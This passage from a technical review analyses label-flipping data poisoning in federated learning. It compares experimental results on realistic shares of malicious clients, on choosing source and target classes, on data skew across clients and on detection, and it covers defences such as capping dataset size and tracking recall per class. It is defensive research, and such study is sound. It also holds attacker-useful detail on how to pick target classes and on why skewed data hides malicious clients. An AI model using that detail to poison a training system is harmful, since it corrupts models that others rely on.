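Shejwalkar and colleagues consider nearly all the shares in these experiments unrealistic for a large deployment. They put the limit for data poisoning there at about 0.1% of clients, mainly because of cost. An attacker who wants many malicious phones must buy them at roughly 25 dollars each, pay for access to a network of hijacked devices, or build such a network through a compromised app. Buying a million phones, or 0.1% of Gboard's installations, would cost 25 million dollars. The attacker must then hide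 the devices from systems that look for malware and abuse. Anyone who managed this could also use the devices to steal login credentials or commit advertising fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach more than 10% of clients, but could probably also control the server, which the usual threat model assumes to be honest.

To measure the damage from a realistic share of malicious clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients with about 50 images each. The server drew 25 clients per round for 1,000 rounds and averaged their updates. At δ = 0.1%, one client was malicious, and it took part in about 25 rounds (2.5%). It relabelled images of every class to lower overall accuracy, which fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

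They attribute this robustness to client sampling, since most rounds include no malicious client and the model can train undisturbed. Drawing more clients per round did not noticeably change the effect of data poisoning, because the expected malicious share stays the same. It does make malicious majorities rarer. At δ = 10%, they occur in about one round in 200 if the server draws five clients from 50, and in fewer than one in a million if it draws 25 from 1,000. At δ = 40%, the same change lowers the probability from 0.31 to about 0.15.

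Even the loss of 1.5 points required a very unusual client. The malicious client in this experiment trained on 50,000 relabelled images, as many as in the entire training set and 1,000 times as many as an honest client had. The researchers built such large datasets by pooling the malicious clients' images and adding slightly altered copies. With more images, a client takes more training steps on false labels, so its update is larger and has more influence on the average.

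The resulting defence is to limit how much data each client may use. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could use at most 100 times the average amount of data in practice, because a phone can process only so much in a round. On CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, they found the damage negligible at δ up to 1% even when malicious clients had 1,000 times the average. They conclude that capping dataset size may protect a large system from data poisoning without a more complicated rule. This defence is unusually well suited to label flipping because the attacker doesn't alter the training software, so the software can enforce the cap.

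A server that weights clients by dataset size, as standard FedAvg does, needs a much lower cap on the amount of data per client than one that ignores dataset size. Under size weighting, a client with 5,000 images among 24 honest clients with 50 each would supply 81% of the round's average. That client has 100 times the normal amount of data, which Shejwalkar and colleagues treat as within the practical range. A cap of 50 images would reduce its share to 4%.

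The same experiments compared label flipping with crafted updates. The introduction of the paper gives these accuracies under plain averaging, where Purchase is a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes:

| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping, δ = 0.1% | Crafted updates, δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

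Crafted updates did more damage than label flipping on all three datasets, with a tenth as many malicious clients. The FEMNIST row is doubtful because the same paper's results section gives the opposite order, with losses of about 5 points for label flipping and 2 for crafted updates. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* also found crafted updates far more harmful than flipped labels. The crafted updates made three types of neural network give essentially random answers.

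This evaluation may understate the damage from label flipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. This comparison hides the swings between rounds that Tolpegin and colleagues observed, and it is appropriate only if the server can identify and keep its best model. The loss of 1.5 points in overall accuracy could also hide a much larger loss in a single class.

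The 0.1% estimate also depends on assumptions. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service can stop an attacker from registering huge numbers of fake clients, and argue that a provider that cannot should fix this before using federated learning. They also expect dropped connections to affect honest and malicious clients equally, but an attacker could keep its phones permanently connected. If honest phones were available a tenth of the time, this would still only raise the attacker's share of available clients from 0.1% to about 1%.

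The two sets of experiments agree more than their conclusions do. At the smallest share that Tolpegin and colleagues tested, one malicious client in 50, recall fell by less than 1.5 points for every class pair and not at all for dogs. Even that share is 20 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues think possible on phones. Label flipping therefore looks like a minor threat to a system with millions of devices, no clever sampling and reliable protection against fake clients. The large losses all occur at shares that are likely only in a much smaller federation.

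### Small groups of institutions

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat federations of institutions separately. They describe the two kinds of system roughly as follows:

| | Many devices | Few institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clients | Phones | Banks, hospitals |
| Number of clients | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 |
| Clients per round | A small fraction | All |
| Data per client | Small, from one user | Large, from many users |

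One study found data poisoning completely ineffective against a federation of 50 institutions, even with plain averaging. But the malicious parties in that test were users, such as a bank's customers, not the institutions themselves. A certain percentage of all users were malicious, and they were either spread evenly, as a small minority of each institution's users, or concentrated in a few institutions, which were then the only ones corrupted. For instance, if each institution has room for 50 users, concentrating 50 malicious users corrupts one institution, or 2% of clients.

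In a small consortium, even one malicious institution is a large share of the clients, and two out of five are 40%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that institutions are unlikely attackers because they are bound by contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk prosecution. Their argument is mainly about crafted updates, which would require an outsider to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training. Flipping labels requires only one change to a dataset before training begins, and an insider with access to the labels could make it. They also give competing banks as an example of clients that do not trust one another.

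Intrusion detection, in which a classifier separates attacks from ordinary network traffic, is the usual setting for such small federations. *BRFID* (2026) models an insider or supplier tampering with one member's labelling process. The clients train decision trees for a shared forest, and the malicious client contributes 100 of the 300 trees. If the forest decides by majority vote, the 100 corrupted trees cannot outvote 200 honest trees that agree, but they can let an attack through when more than 50 of the honest trees also miss it.

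Measurements in this field are harder to interpret. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, had one client in ten flip between 1% and 25% of its labels. Accuracy on one of their two traffic datasets went up and down with no visible relation to the number of flips:

| Labels flipped by the malicious client | Accuracy of the shared model |
|---|---|
| None | 96.8% |
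| 1% | 4.3% |
| 3% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 92.0% |

Flipping 1% of one client's labels changes about 0.1% of all labels. In the experiments by Nowroozi and colleagues, this reduced a two-class model's accuracy from 97% to 4%, yet flipping three times as many labels did no harm. The flips could hardly explain both results, and unstable training is a more likely cause. The researchers chose the learning rate at random, and without any attack the clients' average loss was 0.64, barely below the 0.69 of a model that gives both classes equal probability. They conclude that label flipping fails as an attack because the drop in accuracy reveals it, but their results are too erratic to support that conclusion or its opposite.

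In *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) studied intrusion detection more systematically and found effects that ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the dataset and training settings. A malicious share that is harmless in one system may therefore do serious damage in another, so operators would have to test their own systems.

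A cleaner measurement on ten clients comes from Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*. Their model classifies simple sketches, and malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. The network had already learned the task on central data, with an accuracy of 97.5%, before federated training began. The clients then trained only its last layer for 50 rounds, all of them taking part each time. They held different numbers of circles, so the share of malicious clients and the share of false labels could differ widely:

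| δ | Share of circles relabelled | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the damage depends on the share of source-class examples with false labels, not on the number of malicious clients. Five malicious clients with half of the total weight had no effect, while three did, because those three happened to hold most of the circles, the source class. In the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, the share of malicious clients was the same as the share of source-class examples with false labels, because every client had the same mix of classes.

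The sketch results also fit the idealized threshold much better than the CIFAR-10 results do. The model was unharmed when 21% of the circles had false labels, whereas the CIFAR-10 model had lost 25 points of recall on dogs at δ = 20%. This difference is expected from a linear classifier on fixed, well-trained features, though circles are also easier to recognize than dogs. With 64% of the circles relabelled, the threshold calculation predicts that the model should eventually call nearly every circle a donut. After 50 rounds it called only 12.6% of them donuts, but the figure was still rising. The researchers had also chosen the clients' sketches because the model did badly on them, so the false labels may have been slow to affect how it classified the ordinary circles in the test set.

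One run per setting is weak evidence, and a consortium that trains a whole network from scratch should expect results closer to those on CIFAR-10. For such a group, malicious shares of 10% to 40% are realistic to test. Rahman and colleagues test a 40% share, which means eight malicious members when there are 20 clients.

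## Which classes are attacked and how much that matters

For a given share of malicious clients, the damage also depends on which class the attacker relabels and which false label they choose. The experiments only weakly support the expectation that the attack works best on two classes the model already confuses, such as dogs and cats.

### Six pairs of classes

Tolpegin and colleagues trained a model without attackers and counted how many test images of one class it mistook for another. For each dataset they then chose one pair of classes that the model often confused, one that it rarely confused, and one in between. With 50 clients and IID data, source-class recall fell by this many percentage points (a negative figure is a gain):

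| Source → target | Errors without attack | δ = 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
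| Coat → shirt | 51 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

Airplane to bird, the least confused of the three CIFAR-10 pairs, caused the largest loss at four of the seven malicious fractions, while dog to cat did so at only two. On Fashion-MNIST, the most confused pair never caused the largest loss. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that how often a model confuses two classes before an attack does not necessarily predict how vulnerable that pair is, and that an attacker may find it hard to identify the best pair.

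However, a class cannot lose more recall than it started with. Dog recall started at 69.2% and had fallen to zero by δ = 40%. Airplane recall probably started at about 82%, the level in runs whose last round had no malicious clients, so a loss of 73 points still left about 9%. As a share of starting recall, dog to cat was the most damaging CIFAR-10 pair at five of the seven fractions. By the same measure, shirt to T-shirt was the most damaging Fashion-MNIST pair at only one fraction, so prior confusion remains a poor guide on that dataset.

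Some of the differences are also noise. In a separate comparison at δ = 10% in the same paper, the three CIFAR-10 pairs lost 6.3, 6.2 and 6.1 points, so the ranking in that column of the table means little. The effect of a malicious client in the last round follows prior confusion more closely, at least on CIFAR-10, where it lowered final recall by 8.6 points for airplanes, 12.1 for automobiles and 15.6 for dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, the middle pair again had the largest drop.

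Trousers, the easiest of the six source classes to recognize, lost almost nothing up to δ = 20% but lost 40 points at 30%. This drop resembles the sharp threshold in the idealized calculation, but it occurs at a malicious fraction well below 50%.

### How overall accuracy hides the damage

The harm stays almost entirely within the chosen pair. In the separate comparison at δ = 10%, source-class recall on CIFAR-10 fell by about six points while target-class recall rose by 1.6 to 3.0. The recall of the other eight classes changed by at most 0.34 points in total. If this total is a plain sum, gains in some classes may have cancelled losses in others. These results fit Jebreel and colleagues' point that honest and malicious clients disagree only about the attacked class.

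The rise in target-class recall is misleading, because the model also gives the target label to more images from other classes. When every client in Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch experiment relabelled circles as donuts, the final model classified 489 of 500 test circles as donuts. The test set had about 500 real donuts, so roughly half of the model's "donut" predictions were wrong.

Overall accuracy is the average of the class recalls $r_c$, weighted by each class's share $\pi_c$ of the test set:

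$$A = \sum_c \pi_c\, r_c$$

If only the source class changes, accuracy changes by $\pi_{src}\,\Delta r_{src}$. With *C* equally common classes, this is the change in recall divided by *C*. A loss of 60 points in one class therefore has these effects:

| Equally common classes | Loss of overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 points |
| 10 | 6 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.06 points |

The sketch experiment matches this arithmetic almost exactly. The unattacked model mistook three circles for donuts, so the attack added 486 errors among 5,000 test images, or 9.72 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell by 9.70 points, a difference of one image.

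Gains in the target class further reduce the visible loss in overall accuracy. For dog to cat at δ = 10%, a loss of 6.1 points for dog and a gain of 3.0 for cat lower overall accuracy by about 0.3 points, which an operator would hardly notice among the ordinary differences between training rounds.

Tracking each class separately makes a large loss in one class much easier to detect. Suppose a model with 100 classes scores 70% on a test set with 100 images per class. The standard error is about 0.5 points for overall accuracy and 4.6 points for the recall of one class. A 60-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by little more than one standard error, but it lowers that class's recall by 13 standard errors. A six-point loss would be hard to spot either way, since one or two of the 100 classes will score at least ten points below their true recall by chance. Tracking each class also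 requires labelled test images for every class, which a federated server may not have.

Shah and Ghosh found a related problem in federated image generators. They showed, in theory and on three image datasets, that semantic damage grows in proportion to the effective strength of the poisoning, while deviation from the true target distribution grows with the square of that strength. Halving the strength therefore halves the damage but cuts the deviation to a quarter, so metrics that don't use labels are likely to miss weak attacks.

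### Flipping every class

An attack that permutes all the labels is harder to hide. If each of ten classes loses six points of recall, overall accuracy also falls by six points, compared with at most 0.6 when only one class is affected. The attacker wants to make the whole model worse, which requires changing its predictions on nearly all inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that methods for attacking selected inputs therefore cannot simply be extended to the whole model.

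The usual permutation also pairs classes without regard to similarity. CIFAR-10's classes are numbered alphabetically, so changing *c* to 9 − *c* labels cats as frogs and birds as horses. On Fashion-MNIST, it labels coats as sandals. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only flips of all classes, while Tolpegin and colleagues tested only flips of single pairs, so their results cannot show which kind does more harm to a given class.

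Dynamic flipping chooses the false label separately for each image. In the version by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attacker first trains a stand-in for the shared model on whatever clean data they have, then gives each image the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. Peng and colleagues used the current shared model instead, so the false labels can change as training proceeds.

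The least likely label produces the largest error. If the model gives an image probabilities $p_i$ and the client labels it *k*, the output neurons' errors form a vector whose squared length is

$$\|p - y\|^2 = 1 - 2p_k + \sum_i p_i^2$$

Only $p_k$ depends on the chosen label, so the smallest $p_k$ gives the longest vector, and with it the longest last-layer gradient for that image. Take a picture of a dog to which the model gives a probability of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.01 for truck, the least likely class:

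| Label | Probability | Loss | Length of error vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Truck | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.23 |

Calling the dog a truck almost triples the loss compared with calling it a cat, but lengthens the error vector by only 16%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that whether dynamic flipping was stronger than a fixed permutation depended on the dataset, and that dynamic flipping weakened when the stand-in model had a different architecture from the shared model. One possible reason it is not always stronger is that the least likely label varies from image to image. Some dogs are labeled as trucks and others as ships, and these scattered false labels are less likely to outnumber the true one. When Peng and colleagues trained neural networks on IID data with one malicious client in ten, plain averaging stayed close to the unattacked accuracy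 under both kinds of flipping.

### Are similar classes easier to flip?

Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022), in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, recommend the opposite choice, the target class closest to the source. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one class and doesn't care which other class it predicts, just as a spammer may accept any category except spam. They reason that confusing two similar classes requires a smaller change to the model, which is more likely to survive averaging with many honest updates.

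The attacker measures how close two classes are in one of two ways, depending on what data it has. An attacker with images of every class runs them through the shared model and records the 200 activations of its last hidden layer. It averages these activations within each class to get a center $\mu_c$, then picks the target class with the smallest distance $\|\mu_{src} - \mu_{tgt}\|$. An attacker with only source-class images tries each false label on them and picks the one that gives the smallest last-layer gradient norm.

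By the formula above, the shortest gradient for a single image belongs to the wrong label with the highest predicted probability, which is "cat" in the example. This method is therefore close to choosing by prior confusion. It uses the same quantity as dynamic flipping but picks the opposite extreme. Both rules can make sense because their aims differ. A large error disrupts the shared model more in general, while a nearby target requires a smaller change to the model to alter the prediction.

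Sun and colleagues tested the idea with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round, and began the attack after the model had converged. Their source classes were the digit 2 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the third class of each of the other two datasets. The attack also rescales each malicious update to the typical length of honest ones, so it goes beyond pure label flipping. The fairest comparison is with a baseline that rescales updates in the same way but averages the success rate over different target classes:

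| Source class | δ = 1%, average target | δ = 1%, nearest target | δ = 10%, average target | δ = 10%, nearest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 (MNIST) | 5.1% | 38.7% | 67.8% | 96.8% |
| Pullover (Fashion-MNIST) | 21.1% | 69.5% | 82.8% | 90.2% |
| Bird (CIFAR-10) | 29.2% | 46.3% | 55.0% | 65.4% |

The nearest target did better in every case, and its advantage was smaller at δ = 10% than at 1%. This is evidence that the target matters, but it does not show that the nearest class is the best choice, because an average over targets can be low even if several of them work well. Each figure is the highest success rate within 50 rounds and includes errors the model would have made without the attack, which are more common when the target is a similar class. Such errors can explain little of the result on MNIST, where the model classified 99% of the other digits correctly.

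The two runs in the CIFAR-10 comparison also probably started from different models. At δ = 1%, accuracy on the nine other classes was 59.6% in the baseline and 70.9% with the nearest target, a gap that one malicious client in 100 could hardly cause. The gradient-based method is closer to the baseline, with an accuracy of 59.0% on the other classes, and its success rate was 49.4%. But the method failed on Fashion-MNIST at δ = 1%, where its success rate was 3.7%, well below that of an average target. Sun and colleagues suggest that the structure of that dataset is harder to infer from gradients.

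These results do not directly contradict those of Tolpegin and colleagues, who changed the source and the target together. In their clean model, cats accounted for about 200 of the 308 errors on dogs, and trucks for about half of the errors on automobiles. Birds accounted for only 16 of roughly 176 errors on airplanes, slightly fewer than an even spread across the nine wrong classes would give. If closeness helps, some other target, perhaps ship, should work even better against airplanes. Testing all nine targets for one source class would settle this, but Tolpegin and colleagues tried only one target per source.

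Classes can look alike to people without being easily confused by a model. Perifanis and Pavlidis describe circles and donuts as visually related, yet their well-trained model rarely confused the two, and relabelling 21% of the circles had no effect. An attacker who picks two classes because they look alike may therefore choose an ineffective pair.

### Many classes, text and rare examples

Nearly all the evidence on class choice comes from image datasets with ten classes. Tolpegin and colleagues expect attacks to be much harder to notice on datasets with 100 or more classes, as the arithmetic implies, but they did not test this. Such datasets may also contain more classes that resemble each other. CIFAR-100, for example, has separate classes for maple, oak and willow trees. This similarity would help an attacker if Sun and colleagues are right.

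Shejwalkar and colleagues used datasets with 62 and 100 classes, but they flipped all the labels and reported only overall accuracy, so the loss of 0.1 points on the 100-class shopping records could come from a ten-point drop in a single class. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) compared seven types of model, including random forests and recurrent networks, but left attacks on a specific class to future work.

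None of these experiments used text, although spam filtering is a favourite example of the threat. A spam filter has only two classes, so the attacker has no choice of target, and if spam were common, a large loss of recall on it would be visible in overall accuracy. A keyboard that predicts the next word has thousands of possible answers, so damage to one rare word would be invisible in overall accuracy. Experiments with ten classes of image provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could cause such damage.

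Rare examples may be attractive targets. Xie and colleagues describe an "edge-case" attack that exploits the tail of the data distribution, where errors affect few examples but can seriously harm underrepresented groups. The attack works best when the attacker holds most of the rare examples. When honest clients hold more of them, their updates erase the attack.

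## How uneven data across clients changes the attack

When every client holds the same mix of classes, the malicious fraction δ equals the share of source-class examples with false labels. With non-IID data, δ can differ greatly from that share, and the damage depends mainly on the share of falsely labeled source-class examples.

### The poisoned share of a class

Let $\lambda_k$ be client *k*'s weight in the server's average, and $q_k$ the share of its examples that truly belong to the source class. If *M* is the set of malicious clients, the poisoned share of the source class is

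$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} \lambda_k q_k}{\sum_{k} \lambda_k q_k}$$

If the server weights clients by dataset size, ρ is the fraction of all source-class examples that malicious clients hold. If they flip each label with probability *p*, the share of false labels is *p*ρ. In the idealized calculation, ρ replaces δ, so the model's probability for the source class settles at 1 − ρ, and its prediction for clear images changes when ρ exceeds one half.

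Suppose ten clients hold 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each and one of them relabels dogs as cats. The malicious client always has 10% of the data and 10% of the weight, but it may hold very different numbers of the 5,000 dogs:

| Dogs held by the malicious client | δ | ρ | Settled probability of "dog" for a clear dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 10% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 1 |

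In the first row, a single malicious client outweighs nine honest ones, which have about 222 dog images each. In the last row, the malicious client has no images to relabel, so it sends the same update an honest client would. The attack would still do no harm if nine of the ten clients were malicious but had no images to relabel.

The weighting rule matters when datasets differ in size. If the malicious client held the same 3,000 dog images and nothing else, ρ would still be 60% under size weighting. If the server weighted all clients equally, ρ would rise to about 72%, because each of the malicious client's images would count for more than another client's.

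The intrusion-detection design in *BRFID* shows how such concentration could arise in a small federation. Each of three clients receives 60% of the examples of certain types of network attack, and the clients share the other 40%. One client labels its attack traffic as harmless, so it poisons at least 60% of the examples of the types it mainly holds but, if the sharing is even, at most 20% of the examples of any other type.

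### What skew does to a randomly placed attacker

Skew does not change the average poisoned share. If the malicious clients are a random selection and the server weights by size, the expected value of ρ is δ however the data are divided. Skew changes how far ρ can stray from that average. When a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α divides the source class among *K* clients, the standard deviation of ρ is

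$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta(1-\delta)}{K\alpha + 1}}$$

The number of clients matters as much as α. With δ = 30% and α = 1, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points for 100 clients but 10 points for 20 clients. A federation with fewer clients is therefore riskier at the same α.

For one malicious client in ten, the Dirichlet distribution gives these probabilities:

| α | Client holds under 1% of a given class | Client holds over half of a given class | Client holds over half of at least one of ten classes |
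|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 8% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 86% | 10% | 65% |

At α = 0.1, an attacker who chose the source class in advance would usually have almost no examples to relabel, but would occasionally hold most of that class's examples across all clients. An attacker who looked at the client's own data first could do much better, because a client holds the majority of some class's examples more often than not. The attacker can't see other clients' data to confirm which class that is, but a class that makes up most of the client's own dataset is a reasonable guess.

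### The sketch experiment in detail

The sketch experiment that Perifanis and Pavlidis prepared for a summer school in October 2026 separates ρ from δ. Each of the ten clients held between 1,015 and 1,890 drawings from seven to ten classes. A client received 20 drawings of each of its classes, and a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.35 set the class proportions of the rest. The researchers picked the malicious clients afresh for each setting, so the group of five shares only one member with the group of three. Arranged by poisoned share, the results for relabelling circles as donuts were:

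| Malicious clients | Their weight in the average | Circles relabelled, of 1,381 | Poisoned share ρ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 31 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 296 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 888 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,381 | 100% | 97.8% |

Circles made up about 21% of the three malicious clients' data and about 5% of the five malicious clients' data. Perifanis and Pavlidis argue that FedAvg with fixed features approximately minimizes the loss on all clients' pooled data, so the model should favour "donut" only when most circles carry that label. This explains the run with five malicious clients but not the low success rate with three. The paper does not explain that result, so the explanations below are inferences.

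Slow training, the simplest explanation, does not easily explain why the success rate was only 12.6% after 50 rounds with three malicious clients. The rate had risen from 11.8% over the last ten rounds, and at that pace it would need over 450 more rounds to reach 50%. When all ten clients were malicious, it passed 50% in round 6. In the idealized calculation, the average error on the circle neuron at the start is about 0.64 with three malicious clients and 1 with ten, so the attack with three should begin about two thirds as fast and slow down later.

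The pretrained features may have protected ordinary circles. The clients' circles were the ones the pretrained model had found hardest among at least 5,000 candidates, whereas the model had already trained on 403 of the 500 ordinary circles in the test set. Honest and malicious clients therefore gave conflicting labels to unusual drawings, and the last layer could learn the false labels for those while still recognizing a typical circle. This can be only part of the explanation, because false labels on the same unusual drawings flipped the model's prediction for almost every test circle when no honest client supplied correct labels.

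A third possible explanation is how the clients trained locally. Each client made one pass over its data in batches of 128, or 8 to 14 steps per round, with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Clients restarted Adam every round, so their first step moved almost every parameter by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. A client with 300 circles may therefore have moved the circle neuron only a little further than a client with 70. In that case, the number of clients on each side matters as well as the number of circles, and the seven honest clients had 66% of the weight. The strength of the attack would then be between the malicious clients' 64% share of the circles and their 34% share of the weight.

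This third explanation fits the whole table, since only the run with three malicious clients has one measure clearly above one half and the other clearly below it. But each setting ran only once, and no run fell between 21% and 64% or between 64% and 100%. Spreading the same 888 false labels evenly over all ten clients would show whether concentrating them in fewer clients weakened the attack. To check whether Adam weakened it, the run could be repeated with plain gradient steps.

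### Damage at different levels of skew

The most useful test of skew comes from Peng and colleagues, who kept the attack fixed and varied α. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with ten clients, one of which changed each label *c* to 9 − *c* with probability *p*. Under plain averaging, the shared model reached these accuracies:

| α | No labels flipped | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 | All labels flipped | Loss when all are flipped |
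|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.3 points |
| 1 | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 0.1 points |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 92.8% | 83.3% | 10.8 points |
| 0.05 | 94.7% | 94.2% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 9.0 points |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | 93.7% | 91.6% | 83.1% | 11.1 points |
| 0.01 | 94.6% | 93.6% | 88.3% | 85.1% | 9.5 points |

Here, skew turned a harmless attack into one that lowered accuracy by around ten points. Skew did no harm by itself, since accuracy without flipped labels was about the same in every row.

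The model would lose ten points of accuracy if it misclassified every image of one of the ten digits. This fits the Dirichlet probabilities. With ten clients, each should hold most of the examples of 0.8 classes on average at α = 0.1 and of one class at α = 0.01. It would also explain why the damage did not keep growing as α fell further, since the malicious client could hardly gain a majority in more classes. Peng and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether a single digit accounts for the loss.

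Partial flipping at *p* = 0.6 never lowered accuracy by more than about one point, which is a little puzzling because a client that held a whole class and flipped 60% of its labels would create a false majority. The client may have held less than 83% of the class, in which case fewer than half of the class's labels were false. But that would have to be true at all four of the lowest values of α, so it seems likelier that the model withstood a narrow false majority, as it did with the sketches. Neither pretrained features nor Adam can explain the result here, because this network started untrained and its clients did not use Adam.

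In Peng and colleagues' study, clients also sent an update after every training step. When clients take many local steps on different data, skew can lower accuracy even without an attack. In *Poison to Detect* (2025), clients flip some of their own labels as a detection method. The paper argues that when α is small, differences between clients' training outweigh the effect of the false labels. An experiment with many local steps therefore needs a run without attackers at every level of skew.

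Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, tested four alternatives to plain averaging while five of 20 clients relabelled the digit 5 as 8. With IID data, recall of the digit 5 was 53% to 60%, close to the 60% of an unattacked model. When each client drew 90% of its data from a few favoured classes, recall fell to between 0% and 2%. But recall of the digit 9, which nobody relabelled, also fell to 0% under three of the four rules. The rules themselves evidently lost some classes when the data were skewed, and without an unattacked run on skewed data, the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from false labels. The five malicious clients also all had the same favoured classes. If the digit 5 was one of them, the share of 5s with false labels was far above 25%.

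Milder skew has had mixed effects. Jebreel and colleagues compared IID data with α = 1 and found similar results for handwritten digits divided among 100 clients. They attribute this to the simple dataset and small model, but the large number of clients would also have kept the poisoned share close to δ. For CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, plain averaging and every other method they tested except their own did worse at α = 1 than with IID data. Skew and a larger model made the attack harder to filter out, but plain averaging filters nothing, so its drop in performance must have another cause.

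High skew does not guarantee a successful attack. In *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), a study of intrusion detection with highly skewed data (α = 0.1), one type of label flipping had a success rate of only 1.9% under plain averaging. This would be expected if the malicious clients happened to hold few examples of the source class, but a result at a single level of skew doesn't show a trend.

These experiments suggest that skew increases the damage when it gives malicious clients most of a class's data and reduces the damage when it gives them little. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from α and δ alone. Most of the evidence comes from handwritten digits, a dataset that Nguyen and colleagues warn can make methods look better than they would on harder images.

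### Honest clients that look malicious

Skew also makes malicious clients harder to find. When data is IID, honest clients send similar last-layer gradients, and a malicious client differs from them on two neurons. Honest clients with non-IID data also differ from one another on those neurons because they hold different classes.

The bias gradients show this most clearly. Averaged over a client's data, the error of output neuron *i* is the mean probability that the model gives to class *i*, minus the share of examples labelled *i*. An untrained ten-class model gives every class a probability of about 0.1, which leads to these averages:

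| Client | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" | Average error, dog neuron | Average error, cat neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, all classes equal | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious, all classes equal, dogs relabelled | 0% | 20% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Honest, no dogs and twice as many cats | 0% | 20% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Honest, many dogs and no cats | 40% | 0% | −0.3 | +0.1 |

The malicious client is indistinguishable from the honest client with no dogs, while the honest client with many dogs is furthest from the rest. The weight gradients contain more information because they also depend on the images, but the difference is small if the network gives dogs and cats similar features. As training continues, honest clients' errors shrink, and the malicious client should become easier to recognize. Many local steps counteract this because each client's copy of the model drifts towards the classes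 that the client holds.

Jebreel and colleagues plotted clients' updates for both IID data and uneven data (α = 1). For handwritten digits, the malicious clients were harder to separate at α = 1, even though the network was small. For CIFAR-10, the output layer no longer gave a usable separation, and only the source and target neurons separated the two groups more clearly. In general, the malicious clients' gradients were more alike than the honest clients' gradients, because the malicious clients shared an aim. These observations are judgements from the plots rather than measured detection rates.

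Li and colleagues similarly explain that a malicious client with mixed data still sends correct information about the classes it has not relabelled, so its update can blend in with honest updates that differ widely from one another.

In the most extreme case, each client holds a single class. Jebreel and colleagues divided the handwritten digits this way among 100 clients, with ten holding only sevens and ten holding only ones. Four of the clients with sevens relabelled them all as ones. Only 4% of all clients were malicious, but they mislabelled about 40% of the sevens if the ten clients held similar numbers of images.

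In a plot of the gradients of the source and target neurons, each class formed a separate cluster. The four malicious updates formed their own small cluster next to the honest clients with ones, rather than those with sevens. This is because a client with only ones trains its model to output "1" for every input, and so does a client whose sevens are all labelled "1". Both raise the score of neuron 1 and lower the score of neuron 7. Lowering neuron 7's score doesn't make the malicious updates stand out, because the 90 honest clients without sevens also lower it.

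The malicious clients' images still differ from those of honest clients with real 1s. The shared model gives a picture of a 7 some probability of being a 7, which the malicious clients have to push down, while a client with real 1s has little to correct. This keeps the two clusters of updates apart, but by much less than the distance between honest clients with different digits.

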